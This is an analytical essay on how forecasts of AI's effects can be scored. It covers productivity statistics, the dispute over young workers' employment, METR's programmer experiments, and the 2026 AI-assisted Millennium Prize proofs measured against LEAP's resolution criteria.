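A short calculation gives an idea of how long they might have to wait. Suppose annual growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so that in about two years out of three it falls within 1.5 points of its average. Averaging over *n* years reduces the typical error to 1.5/√*n*. Under the usual statistical test, an effect shows up when it is 1.96 times that error, so the number of years needed is:

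*n* = (1.96 × 1.5 / effect)²

Waiting that long gives only an even chance of detecting the effect. For an 80% chance, 2.8 replaces 1.96.

| AI's addition to TFP growth, in points a year | Years for an even chance | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1,764 | 3,600 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 8 |

The smallest effect is Acemoglu's estimate, and 0.5 points is the low end of Aghion and Bunel's range. The largest is roughly the acceleration that the median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly.

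The standard deviation of 1.5 points is a reasonable assumption because it matches that of annual growth rates for 1955 to 1960, calculated from FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for United States*, but six years are a small sample. If the true figure were 1 point, the waits for an even chance would fall to 784, 15 and 2 years. Quarterly figures vary much more. In an early version of the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* estimates for 2023, annualised growth, adjusted for how hard people and machines were working, ranged from −1.6% in the second quarter to 5.0% in the fourth.

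The calculation also assumes that growth in one year is independent of growth in the next, that AI's effect began on a known date and has stayed constant, and that nothing else has changed the trend. The most favorable assumption is that economists know exactly how fast TFP would have grown without AI. If they estimate that trend from the previous 50 years, waiting longer does not reduce the error in their estimate. The smallest effect they could ever detect would be 1.96 × 1.5/√50, or 0.42 points a year. An effect of 0.5 points would take about 112 years to detect, and an effect of 0.07 points could never be detected.

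Even an effect of 0.5 percentage points a year would, after 35 years, make output about 19% higher than it would otherwise have been. National productivity figures can show fairly quickly whether an enormous boom is happening, but it will take decades for them to show whether Acemoglu or Aghion is right.

### Three measures of the same year

Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it by subtraction:

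TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Any mistake in measuring output, equipment or hours therefore ends up in TFP. *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity* (Fernald, 2014) describes how the San Francisco Fed's series adjusts for one source of error. In a boom, people work harder and factories run for longer, which raises output without any new technology. No agency measures effort, so Fernald infers it from hours per worker, reasoning that a company short of labour will lengthen shifts and push people harder at the same time. The series doesn't correct for some other distortions, such as those from companies' market power or the movement of workers and capital between industries.

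The adjustment can turn an estimated rise in TFP into a fall. In August 2026, the San Francisco Fed estimated that TFP in the US business sector had grown by 1.1% over the year to the second quarter, but that adjusted TFP had fallen by 0.42%. Labour productivity growth averaged about 2.0% over the same four quarters. A forecast that "productivity" would grow by at least 1% would have been right for labour productivity and unadjusted TFP, but wrong for adjusted TFP.

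Investment can also make labour productivity and TFP diverge. If a company buys more computers and its staff produce more with them, labour productivity rises, but TFP includes only the part of the gain that the extra equipment doesn't explain. Heavy spending on data centres and software could therefore raise labour productivity well before it raises TFP. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) puts labour productivity growth in the business sector at 2.5% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2026, compared with averages of 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% during the computer boom of 1996 to 2004.

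The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides history into periods of high and low growth. With data to the end of 2025, the estimated chance that the United States had entered a high-growth period was about 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on adjusted TFP. Neither figure is strong evidence, and neither is specific to AI. But the bank's economists also ran the model with data ending in 1997, when the computer boom was already under way, and the result was similarly unclear. That test probably understates the uncertainty at the time, because it used revised data rather than the figures available then.

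### What professional forecasters missed

The computer boom is also the best test of whether professional forecasters can foresee a technological change. Since the early 1990s, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists how fast US productivity will grow over the next ten years. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* compared the median forecasts with actual growth.

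| When they forecast | Expected growth a year | Actual growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1998 | 1.5% | 2.1–2.7% |
| 2004 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 1.3% | Not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% | Not yet known |

The forecasters missed the boom, then raised their expectations just as it was ending. They lowered their forecast to 1.3% in February 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release, and didn't start raising it until a year later. Kishor concludes that they follow the recent past closely and consistently miss turning points.

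The forecasters still did better in the 1990s than a simple baseline would have. In February 1997, official figures put average growth over the previous decade at only 0.7%. A forecast that this rate would continue would have missed by 0.8 points more than their forecast of 1.5% did. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, also projected too little growth. It raised its ten-year projection from 1.15% in 1997 to 2.7% in 2001, after much of the boom had happened.

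The forecasters' views of productivity and interest rates were also hard to reconcile for many years. In standard theory, faster productivity growth makes investment more profitable and raises real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. But before 2010, the survey's productivity forecasts and its implied real interest rates tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.54. From 2011 onward the correlation was 0.61, which fits the theory better.

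Three decades of surveys provide few independent tests because the ten-year forecasts overlap. Those made in 1995 and 1996, for example, have nine years in common. Only about three separate decades have passed since 1992, and in one of them the financial crisis probably mattered more than any technology. This record is a good reason not to treat the current 1.8% forecast as strong evidence against a boom, but it isn't evidence that a boom is coming.

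### When the statistics change

Forecasters in the 1990s had poor data. The first official estimate of 1996 productivity growth was 0.8%, and years of revisions raised it to 2.7%. Kishor attributes the change to better data on hours worked, a 1999 overhaul of the national accounts, and a decision to treat software as investment. That decision added companies' software purchases to GDP, where statisticians had previously treated them as an expense used up in production.

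A forecast can settle which figure counts by naming a data vintage, the version of the statistics published at a particular time. An early vintage gives a quick answer that may be badly wrong, while a late one may use a definition the forecaster never had in mind. Forecasters could register a plan to score the forecast twice, against the first release and against a release five years later. Comparing the two scores would show how much the answer depends on the revisions.

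Another weakness of GDP is that statisticians can calculate it from either spending or income, and the two totals should match but don't. Fernald weights the two totals equally when calculating TFP, so growth in his series can differ from growth in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures even before any revisions.

Employment figures are also revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the number of jobs each month from a survey of employers, then checks the total once a year against tax records. In September 2025, its preliminary check indicated that there had been 911,000 fewer jobs in March of that year than it had reported. Spread over the preceding 12 months, that is about 76,000 jobs a month, enough to change whether a forecast of job growth is judged correct.

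Sometimes a statistic is never published. The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, so the Bureau couldn't interview households about their work in October. There is no official US unemployment rate for that month, and a forecast of it can't be checked unless the forecaster named a substitute.

Changes in survey questions have been the biggest problem for figures on AI use. According to the American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Census Bureau's large annual survey of businesses asked in 2018 and 2021 whether companies had used any of five technologies, including machine learning and voice recognition, in the previous year. In 2019 and 2023, it asked whether AI had been part of their processes and methods in the previous three years. The 2020 survey asked about using AI for innovation. A company that used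 AI only once, in 2021, could answer "yes" in 2023 if asked about the previous three years but "no" if asked about the previous year. The association's statistics committee concludes that nobody measured AI use consistently from 2018 to 2024.

Measured adoption can depend even more on the unit of measurement than on the survey question. In 2021, 4.8% of US businesses reported using AI, but 44.2% of those with at least 25,000 employees did. If an economy has 99 businesses with ten employees each and one with 990, and only the large one uses AI, then 1% of businesses use AI but half of all workers have an employer that does. A headline about "AI adoption" could correctly use either figure. A registered forecast of adoption should quote the survey question in full and specify that, if the wording changes, the forecast is void or switches to a named substitute.

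### The dispute over young workers

Employment figures for particular groups can show changes that disappear in national totals. The most disputed example concerns Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations that AI could affect. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported, using data from the payroll company ADP, that employment among these workers had fallen by 13% relative to young people in less exposed occupations.

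Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, extended the data to June 2026. The main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, at companies that stayed in the data throughout. They sort occupations into five groups according to how many tasks a language model could help with. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is therefore:

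1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 0.19, or 19%

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. There was no sign of widespread job losses, as total employment rose by about 6% in the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Employers were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them.

The headline estimate rose from 13% to 16% and then 19%, partly because the method changed. The earlier estimates adjusted for company-wide shocks, whereas the latest is a simple comparison. On the simple measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in 11 months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they switched because a simple comparison needs fewer modelling choices, which is a good reason. They also acknowledge that the company-adjusted results changed more when they improved their data processing. If they had registered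 a forecast in 2025 using the original measure, they would have had to report that measure first.

The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but there was no similar pattern where they mostly work with the model. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over. The effect was smaller in each older age group.

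But when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 points to 9. In a second sample it shrinks from 19 points to 6, and a gap of 6 points could be due to chance. It isn't clear whether the adjusted or unadjusted figures better measure AI's effect. AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of its effect. Or graduates may have suffered for other reasons, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, and then the adjusted figures would be more accurate.

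The gap is also much smaller in the national figures. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, and the survey estimate's confidence interval includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, but disagree about education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, the 19% is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

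In Denmark, researchers can link surveys of AI use to official records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared changes among workers and workplaces that took up chatbots with changes among those that did not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Even so, most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and many workers had new tasks such as checking AI output. People who used chatbots were also moving into better-paid occupations, but too few had done so to change average earnings.

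Karger and colleagues note that an earlier version of the Danish study also found a fall in employment among young people in exposed occupations, but the fall was not strongly connected to whether their employer had adopted AI. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI caused the American decline, because if it did, employment should have fallen more at companies that use AI.

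The comparison isn't decisive, because AI could reduce young people's employment even at companies that don't use it. A company might stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt AI next year, or it might lose customers to a rival that already has. The Danish results also cover only the first two years, and the American gap has widened since then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't run the same test because ADP removes employers' names from the data, and they say they have not estimated how much of the decline AI caused.

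### What each side could have predicted

In November 2022, supporters of each explanation could have published a prediction that would have distinguished their explanation from the others. The table lists some possible predictions, with results from the ADP data in every row except the second.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI is replacing junior work | The gap will widen, mainly where people hand tasks over to AI | It did |
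| AI is replacing junior work | Young people's employment will fall more at companies that adopt AI | No strong connection in Denmark |
| Companies hired too many people for exposed jobs in the pandemic | The gap will stop widening once those jobs return to their earlier position | They had returned by late 2022, and the gap widened by about 18 more points |
| Higher interest rates reduced hiring | The gap will mostly disappear among occupations equally sensitive to interest rates | It barely changed |
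| Remote work makes juniors harder to train | There will be no gap among jobs that people can't do from home | There was one |
| The pandemic left graduates less prepared | There will be no gap in occupations with few graduates | There was one |

On this evidence, the pandemic hiring boom can't be the whole explanation. The most exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30, which left them about 17 points below where they had started.

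The table is still much weaker than real registrations would have been, because it pairs predictions with results that are already known, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose most of the tests after seeing at least some of the data. The choice of data can also change the conclusion. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a decline. If both teams had agreed on a dataset and a definition of "junior" beforehand, at least one of them would have had to change its mind or explain why its prediction failed.

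The two sides could still register forecasts for the next few years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* publishes updated figures from the payroll data, which would be enough to check a forecast of the gap's size, but one side of the argument runs the dashboard. A fairer test would also use government data and cover questions on which the two sides disagree, such as whether the gap will persist among occupations with similar shares of graduates.

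### Experiments with forecasts collected first

Researchers can avoid much of the attribution problem by randomly assigning who may use AI. If they also collect experts' forecasts beforehand, they can compare them with the result to see whether experts understand AI's effects as well as they think. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did both in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

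Researchers at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each job. The programmers, who were paid $150 an hour, finished 246 jobs that took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

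| Who | Expected change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| The programmers, beforehand | −24% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% |
| **Measured result** | **+19%** |

The confidence interval for the result runs from +2% to +39%, so the study gives reasonable evidence of a slowdown but leaves its size very uncertain. The raw averages differed by 34%. The study's estimate is lower because it corrects for the jobs with AI, which happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' estimates from before the random assignment. Collecting forecasts first was therefore useful for the analysis as well as for scoring.

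The average expert's forecast was wrong by almost 60 percentage points, even though the experts had detailed information about the study's design. The programmers could predict fairly well which jobs would take longer, and their estimates had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about how AI would affect their speed, and afterwards they still believed it had made them faster. This is a serious problem for surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves.

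The experts gave only a single number, so nobody can check whether they were overconfident or simply unlucky. Becker and colleagues paid most of them up to $50 according to this rule:

Payment = $50 × (1 − squared error), but never less than zero

This would be a proper scoring rule for the average result a forecaster expects if the score had no minimum. Because the score can't fall below zero, errors larger than 1 don't lower it any further, which can make a bold guess more attractive than an honest one. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and say they chose the rule for simplicity.

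The result applies to experts working on large projects they knew very well, with tools now long out of date. The researchers considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two of these were the programmers' familiarity with the code and the unreliability of the AI, whose suggestions they accepted less than 44% of the time. Neither would apply to the same extent with a beginner, a new project or a better model.

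METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The following February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had reduced the original group's time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but considers these figures only very weak evidence of how much.

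The experiment had become harder to run because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once and did something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

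If programmers withhold from an experiment the jobs on which AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has equally long jobs, and AI would save 10% of the time on half of them and 50% on the other half. The average saving is 30%. If the programmer withholds half of the jobs in the 50% group, the experiment will measure a saving of about 23%. This bias would probably grow as AI improved, because programmers would lose more by giving it up.

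METR is considering several other designs. It could pay more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or give everybody the same tasks, which would prevent programmers from holding some back but would make the work less realistic. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. That would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

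These difficulties would also have made it hard to score a registered forecast that AI would speed up programmers in the second experiment. Both central estimates were reductions in time, which suggests the forecast was right, but both intervals include zero, so by the usual statistical test the experiment didn't establish a speed-up for either group. METR also considers the central estimate a poor guide to the real effect. Whoever registered the forecast would have needed to decide in advance whether the central estimate or the interval counted, and how many missing participants or withheld jobs would cancel the question.

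## Can scientific effects be put into questions that resolve cleanly?

Mathematics should give forecasters cleaner questions than an experiment on programmers' speed. A proof is either correct or it isn't, and computers can now check one line by line. In LEAP's second survey, panelists gave the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

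By late November 2026, AI had produced or helped produce computer-checked proofs that settled two more. It still isn't clear whether the question for 2027 will resolve "yes".

### What the experts expected

The 277 experts who took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), in August and September 2025, disagreed widely:

| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | One expert in ten gave at least |
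|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 44.5% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 65.4% |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 95% |

Many of those with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. These forecasters also pointed to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and argued that mathematics suits AI because its results are easy to verify.

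Experts with low forecasts thought the Olympiad was a poor guide to whether AI could solve a Millennium problem. Gifted pupils can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Many thought a solution would need new concepts that current AI couldn't produce. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to work on the Millennium problems.

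The historical record also seemed to favour low forecasts, but the baseline depends on when the count starts. One of the seven problems was solved in 25 years, a rate of about one per 175 problem-years. At that rate, there was roughly a 17% chance that at least one of the remaining six would be solved by the end of 2030, with or without AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, points out that the problems are about 100 years old on average. Counting from their origins lowers the chance to about 4%.

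Other low forecasts were based on the prize's rules. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must appear in a refereed publication, wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute can award a prize. The one prize awarded so far came more than seven years after publication. Mayland took "solved" to mean that Clay had formally accepted the solution, so a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025 to count for 2027. He gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, mainly because of Hassabis's statement.

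LEAP's resolution criteria don't mention the prize. According to Murphy and colleagues, the answer is "yes" if there are credible reports by Clay that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. If AI only helped, five mathematicians who specialise in the field vote on whether its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without credible reports, the answer is "no".

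### The proofs of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an unreleased AI system. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The proof shows that it doesn't, because a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute poses the problem in four versions, and the proof covers the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Clay's rules count either a proof or a disproof as a solution. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours. Writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it took another 17 hours.

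A dispute over credit began at once. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but the company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

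On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a singularity can form without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Two organisations that support work in Lean endorsed that proof a day later, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and that he called it unreadable.

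### One proof, several answers

Whether LEAP's question already has an answer depends on a short statement that the Clay Mathematics Institute published three days after OpenAI's announcement. *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news that the problem "has apparently been settled", referred readers to the institute's rules, and called its process "deliberately unhurried". A lenient judge could call this a credible report that AI has found a solution. The stricter reading seems better, because "apparently" suggests that Clay hadn't yet made up its mind. The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have declared an answer by early December 2026.

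If formal acceptance is necessary, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no". Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the two-year wait would last until September 2028. A "yes" for 2030 is still possible if a journal publishes the proof by the end of 2028.

It is also uncertain whether the five mathematicians would have to vote. OpenAI describes the solution as AI-generated, which would make a vote unnecessary. But the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. If that counts as assistance, each part of the test is open to argument:

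- **Original:** Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach that the AI used, according to Scientific American.
- **Important:** Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the proof by far the most important that an AI model has found, if it holds up. Two weeks later, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that it wasn't telling mathematicians much.
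- **Impossible without the AI:** Buckmaster and Alpöge might have got there without OpenAI's system, but they were using AI too. The wording doesn't settle whether the comparison is with a world that lacks this system or one that lacks AI altogether.

Other forecasting questions about the same achievement have stricter wording. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Mantic's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted" submission to Clay. Clay's rules forbid direct submissions, so the second option can't be met as written. People may design, train and prompt the AI, but the AI must generate the proof.

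| Wording | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Riemann, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sense of "AI solved it or helped" | Yes | Yes |
| LEAP, if any statement by Clay is enough | Arguably yes | Needs a statement by Clay, then probably a vote |
| LEAP, if Clay must formally accept the proof | No for 2027, open for 2030 | No for 2027, open for 2030 |
| Metaculus: independent AI and a journal paper | Not without a journal paper; independence disputable, since mathematicians directed the agents | Probably no, since Alpöge guided the search |
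| Mantic: AI-generated proof and a journal paper | Not without a journal paper | Doubtful, for the same reason |

Questions that require journal publication are especially hard to resolve for the Riemann proof. Referees can't read 17 million lines, so a result that computers have checked could go unpublished for years. Clay can relax some of its publication conditions if experts advise that a solution is probably correct, but forecasting questions rarely include such a clause.

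Metaculus forecasters have given the strict version a 26.8% chance of happening before 2030, while LEAP's median expert gave the looser version 20% by the end of 2030. The stricter version should get the lower probability, since fewer outcomes satisfy it. The Metaculus figure came from only 18 people, so who answered probably mattered more than what the question required. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, another Metaculus question, posted by the user isinlor (2020), stood at 38% in November 2025. Its title doesn't specify how to resolve the question if people and AI solve a problem together.

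Most of this confusion would disappear if organisers split the question. They could publish a formal statement of the problem in Lean beforehand and ask whether a named organisation will confirm a complete proof or disproof by a given date. Choosing the statement in advance matters because Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement it was given, and people still have to check that the statement matches the famous problem. Separate questions could cover the prize and the panel's view of AI's contribution.

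### What a surprise is worth

If LEAP's question resolves "yes" for 2027, the median expert's 10% forecast gets a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If it resolves "no", the 10% forecast scores 0.01. The resolution may depend on how the Forecasting Research Institute interprets "credible reports".

The later deadlines reduce the difference. If Clay formally accepts a proof in 2029, the median expert would score 0.01, 0.64 and 0.16 on the three dates, averaging 0.27, and Mayland would average 0.13. If Clay's statement of September 2026 is enough, the averages are 0.54 and 0.45. Mayland does better either way, despite his 2% for 2027, because he gave higher probabilities for 2030 and 2040.

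A single "yes" wouldn't show that the experts were badly calibrated. Somebody who gives 10% to each of 20 independent events has an 88% chance of seeing at least one of them happen, and people will remember that one. A single result can still help readers choose between forecasters. An expert who gave 44.5% to a "yes" for 2027 considered it about 4.5 times as likely as one who gave 10%. After a "yes", a reader who had trusted both equally should put about 82% of that trust in the first, though one more result in the other direction could undo much of this shift.

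The 10% also combines two judgements:

Chance of "yes" = chance of a proof in time × chance that Clay confirms it in time

One expert might have given a proof a 50% chance, and Clay a 20% chance of confirming it if it appeared. Another might have given a proof a 10% chance and assumed that Clay would confirm it immediately. Both would answer 10%, but only the second should have been astonished in September 2026. The median can't separate these experts, but LEAP's written explanations could help. According to Alexander, leading forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving such a problem that year, which is better evidence that the mathematics itself was a surprise.

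### Papers that mention AI

Most of AI's effects on science will be gradual, and harder to date than a proof. In the same survey, LEAP asked what share of papers in three fields would be "AI-engaged" in 2030. A paper counts if its abstract contains at least one term from a list of AI keywords, such as "deep neural network". The median expert expected the share to rise from 3% in 2022 to 25% in physics, from 2% to 30% in materials science, and from 3% to 30% in medicine.

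LEAP calculates that this would be about five times as fast as the yearly growth from 1985 to 2022. The comparison makes the forecast look bolder than it is because most of that earlier growth came after 2015, as some panelists noted.

A bigger problem is that scientists may stop mentioning AI once everyone uses it, much as they rarely mention using a computer. If 40% of papers use AI and three-quarters of those say so in the abstract, the measured share is 30%. If use later doubles to 80% but only a quarter of those abstracts mention it, the measured share falls to 20%. Some panelists expected publishers' disclosure rules to prevent this, but authors can disclose their tools elsewhere in the paper. The measure also counts papers that criticise AI without using it.

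If nobody updates the original study by the end of January 2031, the Forecasting Research Institute will repeat it or pay somebody else to. The keyword list isn't public, and its creators built it by combining a search for similar words with expert judgement, so a new team could easily produce a different one. The old list would miss new names for AI methods, but a new list would change what the figure measures. When registering the question, organisers could avoid part of this problem by storing the keywords and the program that applies them. They could also check a random sample of full papers by hand to see how much AI use the abstracts leave out.

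### Drugs that AI discovered

LEAP also asked what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. The median expert expected 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040. This was one of the few subjects on which they were clearly more optimistic than the experts.

Sales are a natural measure of a drug's economic importance, but a few drugs account for much of the total. US regulators approve around 50 new drugs a year, and the question covers about two years of approvals, or roughly 100 drugs. Suppose 99 of them sell $100 million each and one sells $5 billion. If AI discovered exactly one of the 100, its share of sales would be 34% for the $5 billion drug and 0.7% for any other. A forecaster who understood AI's role in drug research perfectly could still miss by a wide margin. Also asking how many AI-discovered drugs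 were approved would show whether the error was about science or sales.

Deciding which drugs AI discovered is harder still. LEAP's definition requires a significant use of AI in a process that probably would not have happened without AI capabilities developed after 2022. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute will look for such a use in companies' accounts of their own research, and ask at least five experts if the answer isn't clear. Companies may exaggerate AI's role while investors find it exciting, and leave it out once it becomes routine. One panelist asked whether older statistical methods, such as random forests, would count. Panelists with high forecasts tended to assume a broad definition.

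The cut-off after 2022 makes a large difference to the early dates. Drugs that reach the market have taken 10.5 years on average from the start of human trials to approval. At that pace, a drug that AI designed in 2023 and that entered trials immediately would be approved in about 2033. A Boston Consulting Group study classed 67 drugs that were in trials by December 2023 as AI-discovered, and 24 of them had finished the first phase, which takes about 2.3 years. Most of those 24 must have come from earlier AI, so a strict judge would exclude them. The 5% forecast for 2030 partly reflects the chance that some drugs will move unusually fast and partly the chance that the judge will be lenient.

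For 2030, an organiser could avoid arguments over which drugs count as AI-discovered by listing the candidates already in trials, marking the ones that count, and asking how many will win approval. That wouldn't work for 2040, because scientists haven't yet found most of the drugs the question would cover.

### When a benchmark runs out

Benchmarks seem to avoid these arguments because each answer is right or wrong and somebody publishes the total, but they can stop being useful before a forecast's deadline. LEAP's first survey asked experts and members of the public to predict the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. The best score in April 2025 was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. About 23% of experts expected at least 90%, which LEAP treats as saturation, when a test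 is too easy to measure further progress.

The 94% that Todd reported for September 2026 is comparable with LEAP's forecasts only if it covers the same problems. LEAP's question covers Tiers 1 to 3 as they stood in April 2025 and excludes Tier 4, a later set of problems that could take experts weeks or months. A very high score on Tier 4 would make a high score on the easier tiers likely, but it wouldn't resolve LEAP's question.

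Murphy and colleagues planned for several ways the benchmark could fail. If Epoch AI changes the original problems, the Forecasting Research Institute will pay for a test on the old set. If nobody has published a score in the year before the deadline, perhaps because the test has become too easy, at least three outside experts will help settle the answer. If models have seen the problems in training, the institute can adjust the score or disqualify it. These rules are sensible, though the last gives the institute a lot of freedom. A fixed limit would help. For example, the institute could exclude any model whose score falls by more than five points on new problems of the same difficulty.

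Even a well-maintained benchmark can't measure how much AI improves beyond a perfect score. An expert whose median was 75% can be at most 25 points too low, however fast AI improves. Under the quantile loss, the largest penalty for being too low is therefore 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, whether AI gets a perfect score in 2026 or in 2030. Asking when the score will first pass 90% would distinguish those outcomes, because a forecast four years too late has a much larger error than one four months too late.

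METR's time horizon, an estimate of the length of task that AI can complete, has a practical ceiling, though it has no maximum score. To estimate it, researchers need tasks long enough that the AI often fails, and a measure of how long each one takes a person. The May 2026 estimate of 3.1 hours would reach 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, in fewer than six doublings. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid programmers in its first experiment, one person's attempt at a task that long would cost $24,000. Twenty such tasks with three attempts each would cost $1.44 million, and a developer might release a better model before the attempts were finished.

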